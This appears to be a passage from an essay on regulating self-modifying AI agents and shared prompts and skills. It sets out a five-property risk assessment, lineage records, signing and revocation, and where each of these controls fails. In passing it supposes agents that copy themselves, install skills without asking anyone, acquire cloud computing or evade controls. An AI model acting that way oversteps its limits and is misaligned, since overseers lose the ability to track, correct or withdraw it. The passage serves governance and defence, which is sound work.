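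Harris's model is about whole AI programs, but scaffolds that rewrite themselves fit it better than today's frontier models do. Shared prompts and skills fit it poorly because people copy parts of one into another, and no one allocates computing to their lineages, since each user pays for their own runs. The owner of a host model can refuse to run a prompt or withdraw the model, but can't stop people from copying the text.

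The recommendation is still useful for public files. Registries influence which skills people copy, so ranking skills by their results on independent tests instead of by downloads would give usefulness more influence on what gets copied. Skill writers would then have a reason to tune their files to the tests, so the registry would need to keep changing the tests.

### Records of descent

Rana and Singh accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but argue that regulators can't use it until someone turns it into things they can measure. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks at the whole system around a model for five properties:

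- **Replication:** whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- **Heredity:** whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist from one instance to the next.
- **Variation:** whether the system can rewrite, fine-tune or merge its parts, or make new tools.
- **Selection:** whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
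- **Access:** whether the system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a command line, cloud computing or a robot.

The list is helpful because it applies to the loop as a whole. A prompt that people share has heredity, variation and some selection, but a person has to make each copy, and the prompt has no access to anything except through the agent that runs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties inside a closed test environment. An agent that edits its own skills, publishes them and installs other agents' skills without asking anyone could have all five, even if its host model never changed.

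Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. To be released, an agent would have to run in a sandbox, pass shutdown tests planned in advance, and be unable to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would sign each variant so they could revoke it, and an independent log would record risky tool use.

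Inside one company, most of these records would be easy to keep, because programmers already store the history of their files. They are harder to keep once a file leaves the company. Anyone can paste a prompt into a new document without its history, and a model can reword it so thoroughly that searching for shared phrases wouldn't find the source. Copied code seldom includes a record of where it came from, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

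A digital signature partly helps with this by letting a platform check that a file came from a particular developer and hasn't been changed since. Changing even a comma invalidates the signature, so a platform could refuse to run any altered version. But someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the check, and the prompt works just as well without a signature.

Records would be more practical for adapters, because nobody can retype an adapter from memory and many developers get theirs from Hugging Face. The site could require uploaders to use its tag for naming the parent, though it would need some way to check the claims.

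Revoking a file is harder than recording it. A publisher can withdraw a remote tool server for all its users at once, but a skill that people have copied into their own projects stays there. Most copies aren't updated when the original changes, so a notice withdrawing a dangerous skill would probably miss most of them unless the platforms that run them enforced it.
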